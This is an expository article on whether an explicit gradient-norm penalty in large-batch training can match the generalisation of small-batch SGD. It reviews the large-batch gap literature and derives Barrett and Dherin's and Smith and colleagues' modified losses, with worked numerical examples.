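# Can an explicit gradient-norm penalty replace the implicit regularisation of small-batch SGD?

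## Small batches, large batches and what counts as implicit regularisation

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train a neural network, adjusts the network many thousands of times, each time using a random sample of the training data called a *batch*. Networks trained with small batches often do better on new data than networks trained with large ones, even when both fit the training data perfectly. One explanation is *implicit regularisation*, meaning that small-batch training favours certain solutions even though nothing in its stated objective calls for them. In theory, this preference takes the form of a penalty on large gradients. Researchers can test this directly by adding the penalty to the objective, training with large batches, and checking whether accuracy rises to the small-batch level.

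### How training proceeds

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, often millions of them. An image classifier takes in the pixels of a picture and puts out a probability for each possible label. The *loss* measures how badly those outputs fit the correct labels. For N training examples it is the average

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta),$$

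where θ stands for all the parameters together and ℓᵢ is the loss on example i.

The *gradient*, ∇L(θ), is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. One *step* of SGD on a batch B is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_B(\theta),$$

where L_B is the average loss over the batch and η, the *learning rate*, sets how far the parameters move. If the batch is the entire training set, the method is full-batch gradient descent, and no sampling takes place.

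An *epoch* is one pass through the training set. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs used in much of this research, has 50,000 training images. One epoch takes 1,563 steps with a batch of 32, 25 steps with a batch of 2,048, and one step with the full batch. Two runs with the same number of epochs process the same number of images, but a run with batches of 32 takes about sixty times as many steps as a run with batches of 2,048.

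A batch holds only some of the training examples, so its gradient differs from the gradient over the whole training set by an amount called the *gradient noise*. In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) write each SGD step as a full-gradient step plus this noise. The noise averages to zero over random batches, and its variance is inversely proportional to the batch size. Increasing the batch from 32 examples to 2,048 therefore shrinks the noise's typical size about eightfold, and a full batch has no noise.

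*Test accuracy* is the share of correct answers on examples held back from training. A large network can usually reach 100% accuracy on its training examples at many parameter settings, and those settings differ in test accuracy. The training method can therefore affect test accuracy as well as training speed.

Many researchers describe the difference between such settings by the shape of the loss around them. At a *minimum* of the loss, no small change to the parameters lowers it. The loss rises slowly around a flat minimum and steeply, in at least some directions, around a sharp one. Researchers usually measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives), which is the curvature in the most steeply curved direction. The informal argument for flat minima is that new data shift the loss surface slightly, and this raises the loss less where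 the surface is flat.

### The gap and its early history

Researchers had noticed before modern deep learning that networks trained with small batches tend to generalise better, but *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) framed the observation in the way people still debate it. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with batches of 256 and again with batches holding a tenth of the training data, continuing until the loss stopped improving. All six networks had higher test accuracy when trained with small batches. The difference was only 0.2 percentage points for a simple network on handwritten digits. For a deep image network on CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, test accuracy was 63.1% with small batches and 57.8% with large ones, although training accuracy was above 99% in both cases.

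Keskar and colleagues also scored each solution by how far the loss could rise inside a small box around it. On the same CIFAR-100 network, the average score was about 13 for small batches and 422 for large ones. They proposed that gradient noise pushes the parameters out of sharp minima and lets them settle only in flat ones, and that large batches have too little noise to do this.

Within a year, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) replied in *Train longer, generalize better*, which attributed the gap to the number of steps. Their 44-layer network reached 92.83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and 86.10% with batches of 4,096 over the same number of epochs. A higher learning rate raised the large-batch result to 89.30%. They then changed batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the network's internal signals using averages over the batch. Taking those averages over groups of 128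 images inside the large batch raised accuracy to 90.50%. Finally, they trained the large-batch network for 32 times as many epochs, so that both runs took the same number of steps, and it reached 93.07%. This closed the gap but took 32 times as much computation.

Hoffer and colleagues also relayed a warning that sharpness depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying all the weights entering a neuron by a constant and dividing the weights leaving it by the same constant doesn't change what the network computes, but it can make the measured curvature arbitrarily large. Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, found that on two networks sharpness tracked the difference between training and test performance as the batch size varied, but that comparisons across optimisers depended on the choice of coordinates. Sharpness is therefore reasonable evidence that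 two batch sizes led to different kinds of solution, but much weaker evidence about why one of them does better on new data.

Training for the same number of steps at every batch size did not resolve the question. In *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Elsen and De (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 steps at each batch size and searched for the best learning rate each time.

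| Batch size | Test accuracy | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 93.5% | 0.232 |
| 2,048 | 94.9% | 0.058 |
| 4,096 | 94.7% | 0.025 |
| 8,192 | 94.6% | 0.017 |
| 16,384 | 92.5% | 0.019 |
| 32,768 | 89.9% | 0.039 |

These results conflict less with those of Hoffer and colleagues than the two titles suggest. Hoffer's large batch was 4,096, and at that size the table also shows almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy drops at larger batch sizes. At 16,384 the network fits the training data better than at 2,048 but scores 2.4 points lower on the test set, so a failure to minimise the training loss cannot explain the drop. Smith and colleagues concluded that gradient noise improves generalisation, but allowed that a differently designed learning-rate schedule might remove the effect. However, a larger batch not only reduces noise but also changes any other effect that depends on how many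 examples the network averages over, so comparing batch sizes alone cannot separate these effects.

A recent experiment shows both the accuracy gap between small and large batches and how easily such comparisons go wrong. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 for 80 epochs without explicit regularisation. Test accuracy, averaged over five runs each, was 85.52% at batch 32 and 83.27% at batch 2,048, and training accuracy was 100% at both sizes. Full-batch gradient descent reached only 36.7% training accuracy and 32.7% test accuracy, which Johannsen interprets as evidence that noise is necessary for effective optimisation.

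A simpler explanation may be that the full-batch run barely moved from its starting point. Eighty epochs take about 125,000 steps at batch 32, about 2,000 at batch 2,048 and only 80 with the full batch. The full-batch run also used a learning rate of 0.001, against 0.005 at batch 32 and 0.10 at batch 2,048, and trained on only 5,000 of the 50,000 images. Multiplying the number of steps by the starting learning rate gives a crude estimate of how far each run could move: 625 at batch 32, 200 at batch 2,048 and 0.08 for the full batch. If the network barely moved, the run cannot show which solutions full-batch training tends to reach. The 2.25-point gap between the two SGD runs is better evidence because both fitted the training set completely, though their step counts also differed greatly.

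### Explicit and implicit regularisation

Regularisation is anything that makes training favour some solutions over others for reasons besides their fit to the training data. Explicit regularisation adds a term to the loss, commonly a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, which encourages small weights. When the preference comes from the training procedure instead, the regularisation is implicit. Early stopping is the textbook example. In linear regression, stopping gradient descent before it converges gives the same solution as running it to convergence with a certain quadratic penalty on the weights.

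The proposed counterpart for small batches is a *gradient-norm penalty*, a term proportional to the squared length of the gradient. In its simplest form the new objective is

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert^2,$$

where λ sets the strength. The version meant to imitate small-batch SGD computes the squared length separately for each small group of examples and averages the results. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) summarises the theory: when the learning rate is small but not vanishing, SGD roughly minimises the loss plus a penalty on each batch's gradient, with a strength proportional to the learning rate.

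The same book gives the example of a training set in which some of the dogs are huskies in snow and no other animal appears in snow. A network may learn that a white background means "dog" and then mislabel a fox in the snow. A batch with no snowy husky does not reinforce that rule. The example is helpful but incomplete, because every husky still appears once per epoch, and at fixed parameters the batch gradients average to exactly the full gradient. Grouping the examples can matter only because the parameters change between batches, which is why the strength of the penalty depends on the learning rate.

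### Three candidate answers

One possibility is that random sampling itself regularises training. On this view, the noise moves the parameters out of regions where a deterministic method would stay, so training without random sampling will fall short of small-batch SGD however carefully it is tuned. Keskar and colleagues made an argument of this kind based on sharp minima. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites work on a different mechanism, in which noise draws a network towards simpler subnetworks, as well as work in which the biases from randomness make no difference in some regimes.

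Another possibility is that small batches regularise by implicitly penalising the gradient norm of each small group of examples, and that the random choice of groups is incidental. If so, a large-batch run that explicitly penalises these norms should match small-batch SGD. The size of the groups should matter too, because a penalty on the gradient norm of one very large group differs from a penalty on the norms of many small ones.

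The remaining, more mundane answer is that small batches give more steps per epoch and that people have spent years finding settings at which they train reliably. Geiping and colleagues point out that existing models and tuning habits developed around small-batch SGD, much of it on CIFAR-10 itself, and ask whether the advantage has become self-reinforcing. If so, more steps and a fair search over learning rates should close the gap without a penalty, as they did for Hoffer and colleagues at batch 4,096.

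More than one of these can be true. Geiping and colleagues propose that better-tuned optimisation and an explicit penalty together replace the noise. An experiment that changes the tuning and adds the penalty at the same time can support that claim, but cannot show how much each contributed.

### What "recovering" small-batch performance means

Papers in this area often report that a method "recovers" small-batch performance. A simple ratio makes the word precise:

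$$\text{share of the gap recovered} = \frac{\text{penalised large-batch accuracy} - \text{plain large-batch accuracy}}{\text{small-batch accuracy} - \text{plain large-batch accuracy}}$$

The share of the accuracy gap that the penalty recovers is 0 if the penalty did nothing, 1 if it closed the gap, and negative if it did harm. In *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022) report CIFAR-10 accuracies of 92.33% with small batches, 90.00% with large batches, and 91.98% with large batches and a gradient-norm penalty. The penalty therefore recovered 1.98 of the 2.33 points lost, or 85%.

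Because the gap is so narrow, small errors in the accuracies can change the ratio noticeably. Within the reported confidence intervals of the three accuracies, the share could be anywhere from 79% to 91%. The ratio also depends on how well the plain large-batch run performed. In the results of Hoffer and colleagues, raising the learning rate alone recovers 48% of the gap by the same measure. If they had compared a penalised run at the new learning rate with a plain run at the old one, they would have attributed the gain from tuning to the penalty. Novack and colleagues avoided this by tuning the learning rate separately for every method.

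If a penalised run reaches a share of 1, the penalty was *sufficient*, in that setting, to make up the lost accuracy. If the run also had no gradient noise, that one clear success refutes the claim that noise is *necessary* for good generalisation. Novack and colleagues' large-batch runs did not meet this second condition. They used batches of 5,120 images as a computationally feasible approximation to the full batch, and gradients computed on a random tenth of CIFAR-10 still contain some noise. Failure is less informative than success, because the penalty may have had the wrong strength or form, and some other noiseless method might still work.

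A penalised run that matches the accuracy of small-batch SGD might reach it by a different mechanism. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) study linear regression with early stopping, where theory gives the exact implicit penalty as a matrix. They fitted a simpler penalty that kept only the matrix's diagonal entries. It differed from the theoretical penalty, yet full training with it produced exactly the same weights as early stopping. Even an exact match in the result therefore does not identify the original procedure's implicit penalty.

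Final accuracy alone cannot show whether penalised large-batch training works by the same mechanism as small-batch SGD, so Novack and colleagues also tracked the size of the small-group gradients throughout training. Penalised runs whose gradient sizes stayed close to SGD's tended to generalise about as well as SGD, but in some settings a run recovered SGD's accuracy without matching its gradient sizes.

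## The penalty in full-batch gradient descent: Barrett and Dherin

The theoretical case for a gradient-norm penalty starts with full-batch gradient descent, which has no gradient noise. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that this kind of training already behaves as if its loss contained a small penalty on the squared length of the gradient. The penalty appears because gradient descent moves in steps of finite size. In their notation E is the loss and h is the learning rate (L and η above), and the modified loss is

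$$\tilde{E}(\theta) = E(\theta) + \frac{h}{4}\,\lVert\nabla E(\theta)\rVert^2.$$

### Steps and the path they approximate

*Gradient flow* is the path the parameters would follow if they moved continuously in the direction of steepest descent, the solution of dθ/dt = −∇E(θ). Gradient descent approximates this path with straight segments, each covering a time h equal to the learning rate. This is the explicit Euler method. After one step, its error from the true path is of order h², so halving the learning rate cuts that error to about a quarter.

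The error is systematic. Ernst Hairer, a numerical analyst, gives the example of a simple mechanical system for which the explicit Euler method spirals outwards although the true motion does not. Because the error is regular, one can look for a slightly different equation whose exact solution passes through the discrete steps, and then study that equation. This is called *backward error analysis*. *Rod Flow* (2026) traces the name to Wilkinson's work on linear algebra in the 1960s, where the question was which small change to a problem would make a computed answer exactly right.

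### Deriving the modified loss

Let f(θ) = −∇E(θ) be the velocity of gradient flow. The aim is to find a corrected velocity

$$\tilde{f} = f + h f_1 + h^2 f_2 + \cdots$$

whose continuous path lands where the gradient step lands. A Taylor expansion gives the position after time h on the corrected path:

$$\theta(h) = \theta + h\tilde{f} + \frac{h^2}{2}\tilde{f}'\tilde{f} + O(h^3),$$

where the prime denotes the matrix of derivatives with respect to the parameters. The h² term is there because the velocity changes along the way. Substituting the series for the corrected velocity and collecting powers of h gives

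$$\theta(h) = \theta + h f + h^2\left(f_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} f' f\right) + O(h^3).$$

A gradient step ends at exactly θ + hf, with no h² term, so the bracket must be zero and f₁ = −½f′f. The derivative of −∇E is minus the Hessian H, which makes f′f equal to H∇E. By the chain rule, the gradient of ‖∇E‖² is 2H∇E. Therefore

$$f_1 = -\tfrac{1}{2}H\nabla E = -\tfrac{1}{4}\nabla\lVert\nabla E\rVert^2,$$

and f + hf₁ is the downhill direction of the modified loss. The error after one step is now of order h³ instead of h².

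Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, explain where the factor of one half comes from. They divide the time h into n small steps. Each step starts where the last one ended, so every earlier step slightly alters the velocity of every later one. There are n(n−1)/2 such pairs, and each contributes an amount proportional to (h/n)². As n grows, the total approaches (h²/2)f′f. A single step of size h contains no such pairs, so it misses this contribution.

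The penalty can also be explained by comparing how far a gradient step and gradient flow travel. Where the loss curves upwards along the direction of travel, the slope becomes gentler on the way down, so gradient flow slows. A gradient step uses the initial slope throughout, so it travels further. Gradient flow would need a steeper loss to travel as far in the same time, and the penalty adds that steepness.

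The derivation matches a single step, but *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) points out that the same flow can also approximate many steps. Its accuracy depends on the learning rate h. The full series of corrections generally diverges, so it has to be cut off, and Barrett and Dherin keep only the first. They cite a standard result that puts the upper limit on h at a constant times R/M, where M bounds the gradient within a distance R of the starting point. They did not calculate this limit for a real network, but judged from their experiments that it allows much of the range of learning rates people use. The result also assumes a smooth loss, whereas the networks they trained on handwritten digits used ReLU units, which have a kink at zero.

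The method does not depend on the details of gradient descent, and Barrett and Dherin suggested applying it to other training algorithms. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) applied it to Adam and RMSProp, two popular algorithms that scale each parameter's step separately.

### A one-parameter example

The simplest test is a parabola, E(x) = (k/2)x², with curvature k. Its gradient is kx, so one gradient step of size h multiplies x by 1 − hk. Gradient flow for time h multiplies x by e^(−hk). The modified loss is also a parabola, with curvature k(1 + hk/2), so its flow for time h multiplies x by e^(−hk − (hk)²/2).

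| hk | Gradient step | Original flow | Modified flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9500 | 0.9512 | 0.9500 |
| 0.1 | 0.9000 | 0.9048 | 0.9003 |
| 0.5 | 0.5000 | 0.6065 | 0.5353 |
| 1.0 | 0.0000 | 0.3679 | 0.2231 |
| 1.5 | −0.5000 | 0.2231 | 0.0724 |

At hk = 0.1, the modified flow is about fifteen times closer to the gradient step than the original flow is. At hk = 1.5, the step overshoots the minimum and lands at −0.5, while the modified flow ends at about +0.07. Further correction terms would not help, because no continuous descent path on a one-dimensional loss can cross the minimum.

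Gradient descent still converges at hk = 1.5, because each step halves the distance to the minimum. It becomes unstable only above hk = 2. The approximation therefore fails at step sizes where training still works, which matters because large networks often train close to the stability limit.

### Two parameters and a curve of minima

A parabola has one minimum, so the penalty can change how fast training gets there but not where it ends. To show a change of destination, Barrett and Dherin used a model with two parameters, a and b, which predicts abx from an input x. They trained it on the single example x = 1, y = 0.6, with the loss

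$$E(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - abx)^2.$$

Every pair with ab = 0.6 fits the example perfectly, and these pairs form a curve. The squared gradient length is 2(a² + b²)x²E, so the modified loss is

$$\tilde{E} = E\left(1 + \frac{h}{2}(a^2+b^2)x^2\right).$$

The penalty is zero on exactly the same curve as E, but away from the curve its slopes differ from E's. It speeds up the descent and also pulls the parameters towards the origin with a force proportional to the current loss. The pull fades as the loss reaches zero, but by then it has changed the path, which determines the point on the curve that training reaches.

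Under gradient flow, b² − a² stays constant, but a gradient step with x = 1 multiplies it by exactly 1 − h²r², where r = 0.6 − ab is the current error. Each step brings the two parameters closer to equal size as long as h|r| is less than 1. The modified flow shrinks b² − a² at the same rate, to leading order in h.

One of Barrett and Dherin's starting points was a = 2.8, b = 3.5. From there, gradient flow ends near a = 0.283, b = 2.119. Gradient descent with their moderate learning rate of 0.025 ends near a = 0.297, b = 2.023. Sharpness at a minimum of this model is a² + b², which is about 4.57 for gradient flow and 4.18 for gradient descent. The flattest minimum, where a and b are equal, has a sharpness of 1.2, so the implicit penalty achieves only a small part of the possible reduction.

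Raising the learning rate increases the effect, but only up to a point. Barrett and Dherin found that at a learning rate of 0.18, gradient descent bounced across the loss surface and the modified loss no longer described its path. They then added an explicit penalty to the loss and trained with tiny steps. They made this penalty as strong as the implicit one would be at a learning rate of 1, where ordinary gradient descent would diverge, and the parameters ended in the flattest part of the curve.

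Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, proved a related result for scalar networks, which multiply a chain of single numbers in the same way. They showed that as gradient descent trains the network, the minimum that gradient flow would reach from the current weights becomes steadily less sharp, even while the loss oscillates.

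The two-parameter model cannot show that flatter minima predict better, though, because its output depends only on the product ab, so every point on the curve of minima gives the same prediction for every input. Barrett and Dherin report slightly lower test error with stronger explicit penalties, but the difference cannot come from which exact minimum a run reaches. Perhaps some runs stopped just short of the curve.

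### Local minima and saddle points

Barrett and Dherin stress that the implicit penalty does not help gradient descent escape local minima. At a local minimum of E the gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero too. At nearby points E is at least as high and the penalty cannot be negative, so the point is also a local minimum of the modified loss. Training that follows the modified loss stays in its basin.

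This separates their mechanism from the one Keskar and colleagues proposed, in which noise moves the parameters out of sharp minima. The penalty acts earlier, steering the parameters towards flatter regions while the loss is still falling. It can matter only where training can reach more than one nearby solution, as it can along the curve ab = 0.6 and probably in networks with far more parameters than training examples.

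A strong explicit penalty can also trap gradient descent at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. In a direction with curvature −c, moving a distance x from the saddle lowers the loss by (c/2)x² and raises a penalty of strength μ on the squared gradient length by μc²x². If μ is greater than 1/(2c), the penalty rises by more than the loss falls, so the penalised loss no longer decreases in that direction. A penalty can therefore be too strong even if the computer can minimise it accurately.

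### Experiments on handwritten digits

Barrett and Dherin next looked for the predicted pattern in networks that classify MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained networks with five layers of 50 to 1,600 units each (roughly 50,000 to 11.5 million parameters) at seven learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. They kept only the networks that reached 100% training accuracy and compared them at the point in training when each had its highest test accuracy.

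The timing of the comparison matters because gradients shrink as any network learns, and a higher learning rate can make them shrink sooner. Barrett and Dherin therefore also compared networks after equal numbers of steps and after equal training time, which they defined as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The ratio of the average squared gradient to the loss was smaller at higher learning rates in every comparison.

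Networks trained with higher learning rates also had higher test accuracy, although accuracy ranged only from about 97% to 99%. In a separate test on networks with 400 units per layer, Barrett and Dherin multiplied every trained parameter by a random factor. The networks trained with higher learning rates lost less accuracy, as expected if they had settled in flatter regions.

These results fit the theory, but the learning rate affects many things besides the penalty. The main runs also used SGD with batches of 32, so they contained gradient noise that the derivation leaves out. But Barrett and Dherin varied the batch size from 2 to the full training set for the networks with 400 units per layer, and found the same link between small gradients and high test accuracy.

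The evidence about network size is weaker. The penalty is (h/4)‖∇E‖² for a network of any size. Barrett and Dherin write it as the *average* squared gradient per parameter, multiplied by a strength of hm/4, where m is the number of parameters. This makes regularisation appear stronger in larger networks, but the m in the strength cancels the division by m in the average. That division also makes the average smaller in a larger network even when the gradient's total length is unchanged. Larger networks did score higher on the test set, but the derivation does not show that the penalty is the reason.

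More recently, Rudoler and colleagues tested the formula by estimating the penalty's strength from training. They measured how far gradient descent departed from gradient flow, fitted the strength that best explained the difference, and compared it with Barrett and Dherin's value. They also reproduced the trends linking a stronger implicit penalty to smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. Their work tests how the parameters move but does not establish how much of the gain in accuracy comes from the penalty.

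### Adding the penalty explicitly

Barrett and Dherin added the penalty to the loss explicitly, with a strength μ that they could set freely, to separate its effect from the learning rate's other effects. In theory, training with a very small learning rate and μ = 0.025 should follow roughly the same path as ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate h of 0.1, because the implicit penalty has strength h/4, which is then 0.025.

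Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, had already penalised gradients with respect to a network's *inputs*, so that a small change in an input would have little effect on the output. Barrett and Dherin's penalty uses gradients with respect to the *parameters*, so it favours parameter values where a small change has little effect on the training loss.

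Barrett and Dherin tried the explicit penalty on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 image network, and it raised test accuracy by more than 12 percentage points. They regarded this as a control experiment, because if adding the term directly had not clearly improved accuracy, their claim that the implicit version helps would have been in doubt.

The 12-point gain is striking but hard to interpret, because Barrett and Dherin show the result as training curves and give neither the two accuracies nor the value of μ in the text. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the unpenalised network must have scored below 88%. Other CIFAR-10 networks, with different designs and training recipes, scored 92% to 95% in the small-batch experiments described earlier. The penalty may therefore have partly compensated for a weak baseline, for instance one with too low a learning rate, and a well-tuned network might gain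 much less.

The ResNet-18 runs used batches of 512, so they did not test noiseless training either. The evidence that a gradient-norm bias can exist without noise comes from the derivation and the two-parameter model, which has only one training example, so every step uses the full batch. They make a solid case that finite steps alone are enough to favour flatter solutions.

If full-batch gradient descent already carries a gradient-norm penalty, the presence of that penalty cannot explain why small batches do better than large ones. Small-batch SGD would need a stronger or different penalty, and in the version that Smith and colleagues derived in 2021, the penalty applies to each batch's own gradient. Barrett and Dherin compared a penalised network with an unpenalised one, but did not test whether the penalised network could match small-batch SGD. Their 12-point gain therefore does not show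 how much of the gap between small and large batches an explicit penalty recovers.

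## The penalty in small-batch SGD: Smith and colleagues

Small-batch SGD carries a gradient-norm penalty of its own, and it measures something different from the full-batch penalty. In their 2021 paper, Smith and colleagues showed that SGD on average follows the downhill path of the modified loss

$$\tilde{L}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\lVert\nabla L_k(\theta)\rVert^2,$$

where η is the learning rate, m is the number of batches in an epoch and L_k is the average loss on batch k. (They write C for the loss and ε for the learning rate.) Full-batch gradient descent penalises the squared length of the average gradient. SGD penalises the average of the squared lengths, which is larger whenever the batch gradients differ.

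The result covers the usual form of SGD, which shuffles the training set, divides it into m non-overlapping batches, and uses each batch once per epoch.

### Why the order of the batches matters

Suppose an epoch has only two batches, with gradients g₁ and g₂ and Hessians H₁ and H₂ at the starting point. SGD takes a step using batch 1 and then computes the gradient of batch 2 at the new position. To first order, that gradient is g₂ − ηH₂g₁, so the two steps together move the parameters by

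$$-\eta(g_1+g_2) + \eta^2 H_2 g_1 + O(\eta^3).$$

If batch 2 came first, the η² term would be H₁g₂ instead. The two runs use the same data but end at slightly different parameters.

A velocity can be the downhill direction of some function only if its matrix of derivatives is symmetric. The matrices for H₂g₁ and H₁g₂ are generally not symmetric, so neither term alone generally gives a modified loss. The average over both batch orders, ½(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂), is half the gradient of the dot product g₁·g₂, so this correction can be written as a loss and does not depend on which batch came first.

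Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, keep the actual order of the batches by holding each earlier batch's gradient at its value at the starting point. This turns H₂g₁ into the gradient of a dot product without averaging over orders. Their modified loss for n steps penalises the size of the average gradient of the n batches, and it is lower when each batch's gradient points the same way as the gradients of the batches before it.

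This version works for as few as two steps, so it needs a much weaker assumption about the learning rate than a result for a whole epoch. However, the modified loss changes with every new starting point, so it describes a short stretch of training and does not identify a single bias that lasts throughout. Rosca and Deisenroth left experiments to future work.

### From two batches to an epoch

With m batches, every pair contributes a term like H₂g₁. Averaged over all orders, one epoch moves the parameters by

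$$-m\eta\nabla L + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq j}H_j g_k + O(m^3\eta^3).$$

The double sum leaves out the pairs in which a batch would meet itself. Adding those pairs and subtracting them again gives

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq j}H_j g_k = \frac{m^2\eta^2}{2}H\nabla L - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_j H_j g_j,$$

where H is the Hessian of the full loss. Gradient flow on the original loss, run for the same total time mη, moves the parameters by −mη∇L + (m²η²/2)H∇L. SGD differs from it only by the last sum, which equals −(η²/4) times the gradient of Σ‖g_j‖². Dividing by the time mη turns this into an extra velocity, and that velocity is the downhill direction of the penalty in the modified loss.

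The self-pairs are the interactions that a single gradient step leaves out, as in the full-batch case. This happens once per batch in SGD, so the penalty is a sum over batches. With a single batch (m = 1), the formula reduces to Barrett and Dherin's.

The order of the batches does not have to be random. Smith and colleagues point out that if one epoch runs through the batches in some order and the next reverses it, the effects of order cancel at this level of accuracy, and a single deterministic run follows the modified loss. In theory, therefore, the penalty comes from updating on small batches and does not depend on random shuffling.

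### Four gradients

The average squared batch gradient is the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the batch gradients around it. Averaging over all the ways to divide N examples into batches of B gives the expected modified loss

$$L + \frac{\eta}{4}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 + \frac{\eta}{4}\cdot\frac{N-B}{N-1}\cdot\frac{\Gamma}{B},\qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\nabla\ell_i-\nabla L\rVert^2.$$

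Γ is the variance of the per-example gradients. Averaging over B examples divides this variance by B, and the factor (N−B)/(N−1) applies because a batch never contains the same example twice. That factor is zero when the batch is the whole training set.

If a model has one parameter and four training examples with gradients 3, 1, −1 and −3, the average gradient is 0 and Γ is 5.

| Grouping | Group gradients | Average squared gradient |
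|---|---|---|
| Four groups of one | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 5 |
| {3, 1} and {−1, −3} | 2, −2 | 4 |
| {3, −1} and {1, −3} | 1, −1 | 1 |
| {3, −3} and {1, −1} | 0, 0 | 0 |
| One group of four | 0 | 0 |

The values for the three ways of forming pairs average 5/3, which matches the formula's (2/3) × (5/2). The penalty is η/4 times each of these values.

Full-batch gradient descent would stop at this point because the full gradient is zero. The full-batch penalty is also zero, as it would be at a point where all four examples had zero gradient. A penalty on groups of one is 5 at the first point and 0 at the second. In a network with many parameters, a path of constant loss might connect two such points. Full-batch descent would not move along it, but SGD would on average drift towards the point where the individual gradients are zero.

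Every local minimum of the loss remains a local minimum of the modified loss under Barrett and Dherin's penalty, but under the small-batch penalty even a global minimum of the loss may not be a local minimum of the modified loss, because the batch gradients there can be large and point in opposing directions. If a network fits every training example exactly, however, all the individual gradients are zero, so the original and modified losses have the same global minima, and the penalty can only influence which of them training reaches.

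### Learning rate and batch size

When the training set is much larger than the batch, the variance term is close to ηΓ/(4B). If this term is also much larger than the full-gradient term, the penalty depends on the learning rate and the batch size only through their ratio, η/B. This gives a reason for the *linear scaling rule*, the common practice of raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size.

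On CIFAR-10, increasing the batch size from 32 to 2,048 at the same learning rate makes the variance term about 67 times smaller. Restoring the term through the learning rate alone would require a rate about 67 times as high, which could easily make training unstable.

### Batches that do not overlap

The variance term depends on using every example exactly once per epoch. In the four-gradient case, suppose SGD takes its first step on the example with gradient 3. The three remaining gradients average −1, so the later steps tend to go in the opposite direction. If SGD instead drew each example at random from all four, the next gradient would average 0 regardless of the earlier draws.

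Beneventano (2023), in *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement*, showed that this dependence between batches is the only source of the variance penalty on the average path. When SGD samples with replacement, each batch is a fresh draw from the whole training set, so the Hessian of one batch is independent of the gradient of another. Each pair of steps then contributes H∇L on average, as in full-batch gradient descent, and only the full-gradient penalty remains at this order.

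SGD with replacement can still favour some solutions, because its random fluctuations can also move the parameters. Beneventano trained a small network on synthetic data with full-batch gradient descent until it settled in a poor local minimum, then started both kinds of SGD from that point. Both reached a global minimum of the training loss, but SGD without replacement did so sooner and oscillated less. The penalty on the average path therefore sped up the escape but was not essential to it, at least in this small example. Beneventano did not measure accuracy on new data in this experiment.

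### Adding the penalty and taking it away

Smith and colleagues tested their formula much as Barrett and Dherin had tested theirs, by adding the penalty explicitly and training with a low learning rate. They replaced η in the modified loss with a freely chosen strength λ. If the penalty explains why higher learning rates give better test accuracy, raising λ at a low learning rate should have a similar effect to raising the learning rate.

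Smith and colleagues used a 10-1 Wide-ResNet, a small image network with 10 layers, because the extra derivatives needed for the penalty typically make training take 5 to 10 times as much computation. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with batches of 32, or about 10 million steps. To stay close to the theory, they left out momentum, learning-rate decay and batch normalisation.

With the learning rate fixed at 2⁻⁹ (about 0.002), test accuracy first rose and then fell as Smith and colleagues increased λ. It peaked at λ = 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016), which was also the best learning rate without the explicit penalty. This match is more informative than a gain in accuracy alone, because in theory λ should regularise as strongly as a learning rate of the same value. The match is only approximate, though, since the reported values are powers of two and the penalised run also had a weak implicit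 penalty from its own learning rate.

The explicit penalty also changed which learning rates worked best. Without it, test accuracy peaked at a learning rate 16 times the rate at which training accuracy peaked. With λ = 2⁻⁶, both peaked at the same learning rate, 2⁻⁸. The extra benefit of a high learning rate for test accuracy had largely disappeared, as one would expect if that benefit came from SGD's implicit form of the penalty.

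For each setting, Smith and colleagues trained the model seven times, took each run's highest test accuracy at any point in training, and averaged the best five. Choosing that point by test accuracy inflates every result, but it doesn't obviously favour either method. Smith and colleagues warn that runs with low learning rates may not have fully converged.

The best λ and the best learning rate matched less closely on a second dataset, Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. Smith and colleagues trained a fully connected network on it with batches of 16. The best λ was 2⁻² and the best learning rate was 2⁻⁵, a factor of eight apart. A λ of 2⁻⁴ gave almost the same accuracy as the best learning rate, so the discrepancy is partly due to the flat curve of accuracy against λ. But the stronger penalty did better still, which simply exchanging λ for the learning rate does not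 explain.

They also varied the batch size on both datasets while keeping λ proportional to it. Test accuracy stayed roughly constant, as the variance term predicts, though smaller batches did slightly better on Fashion-MNIST.

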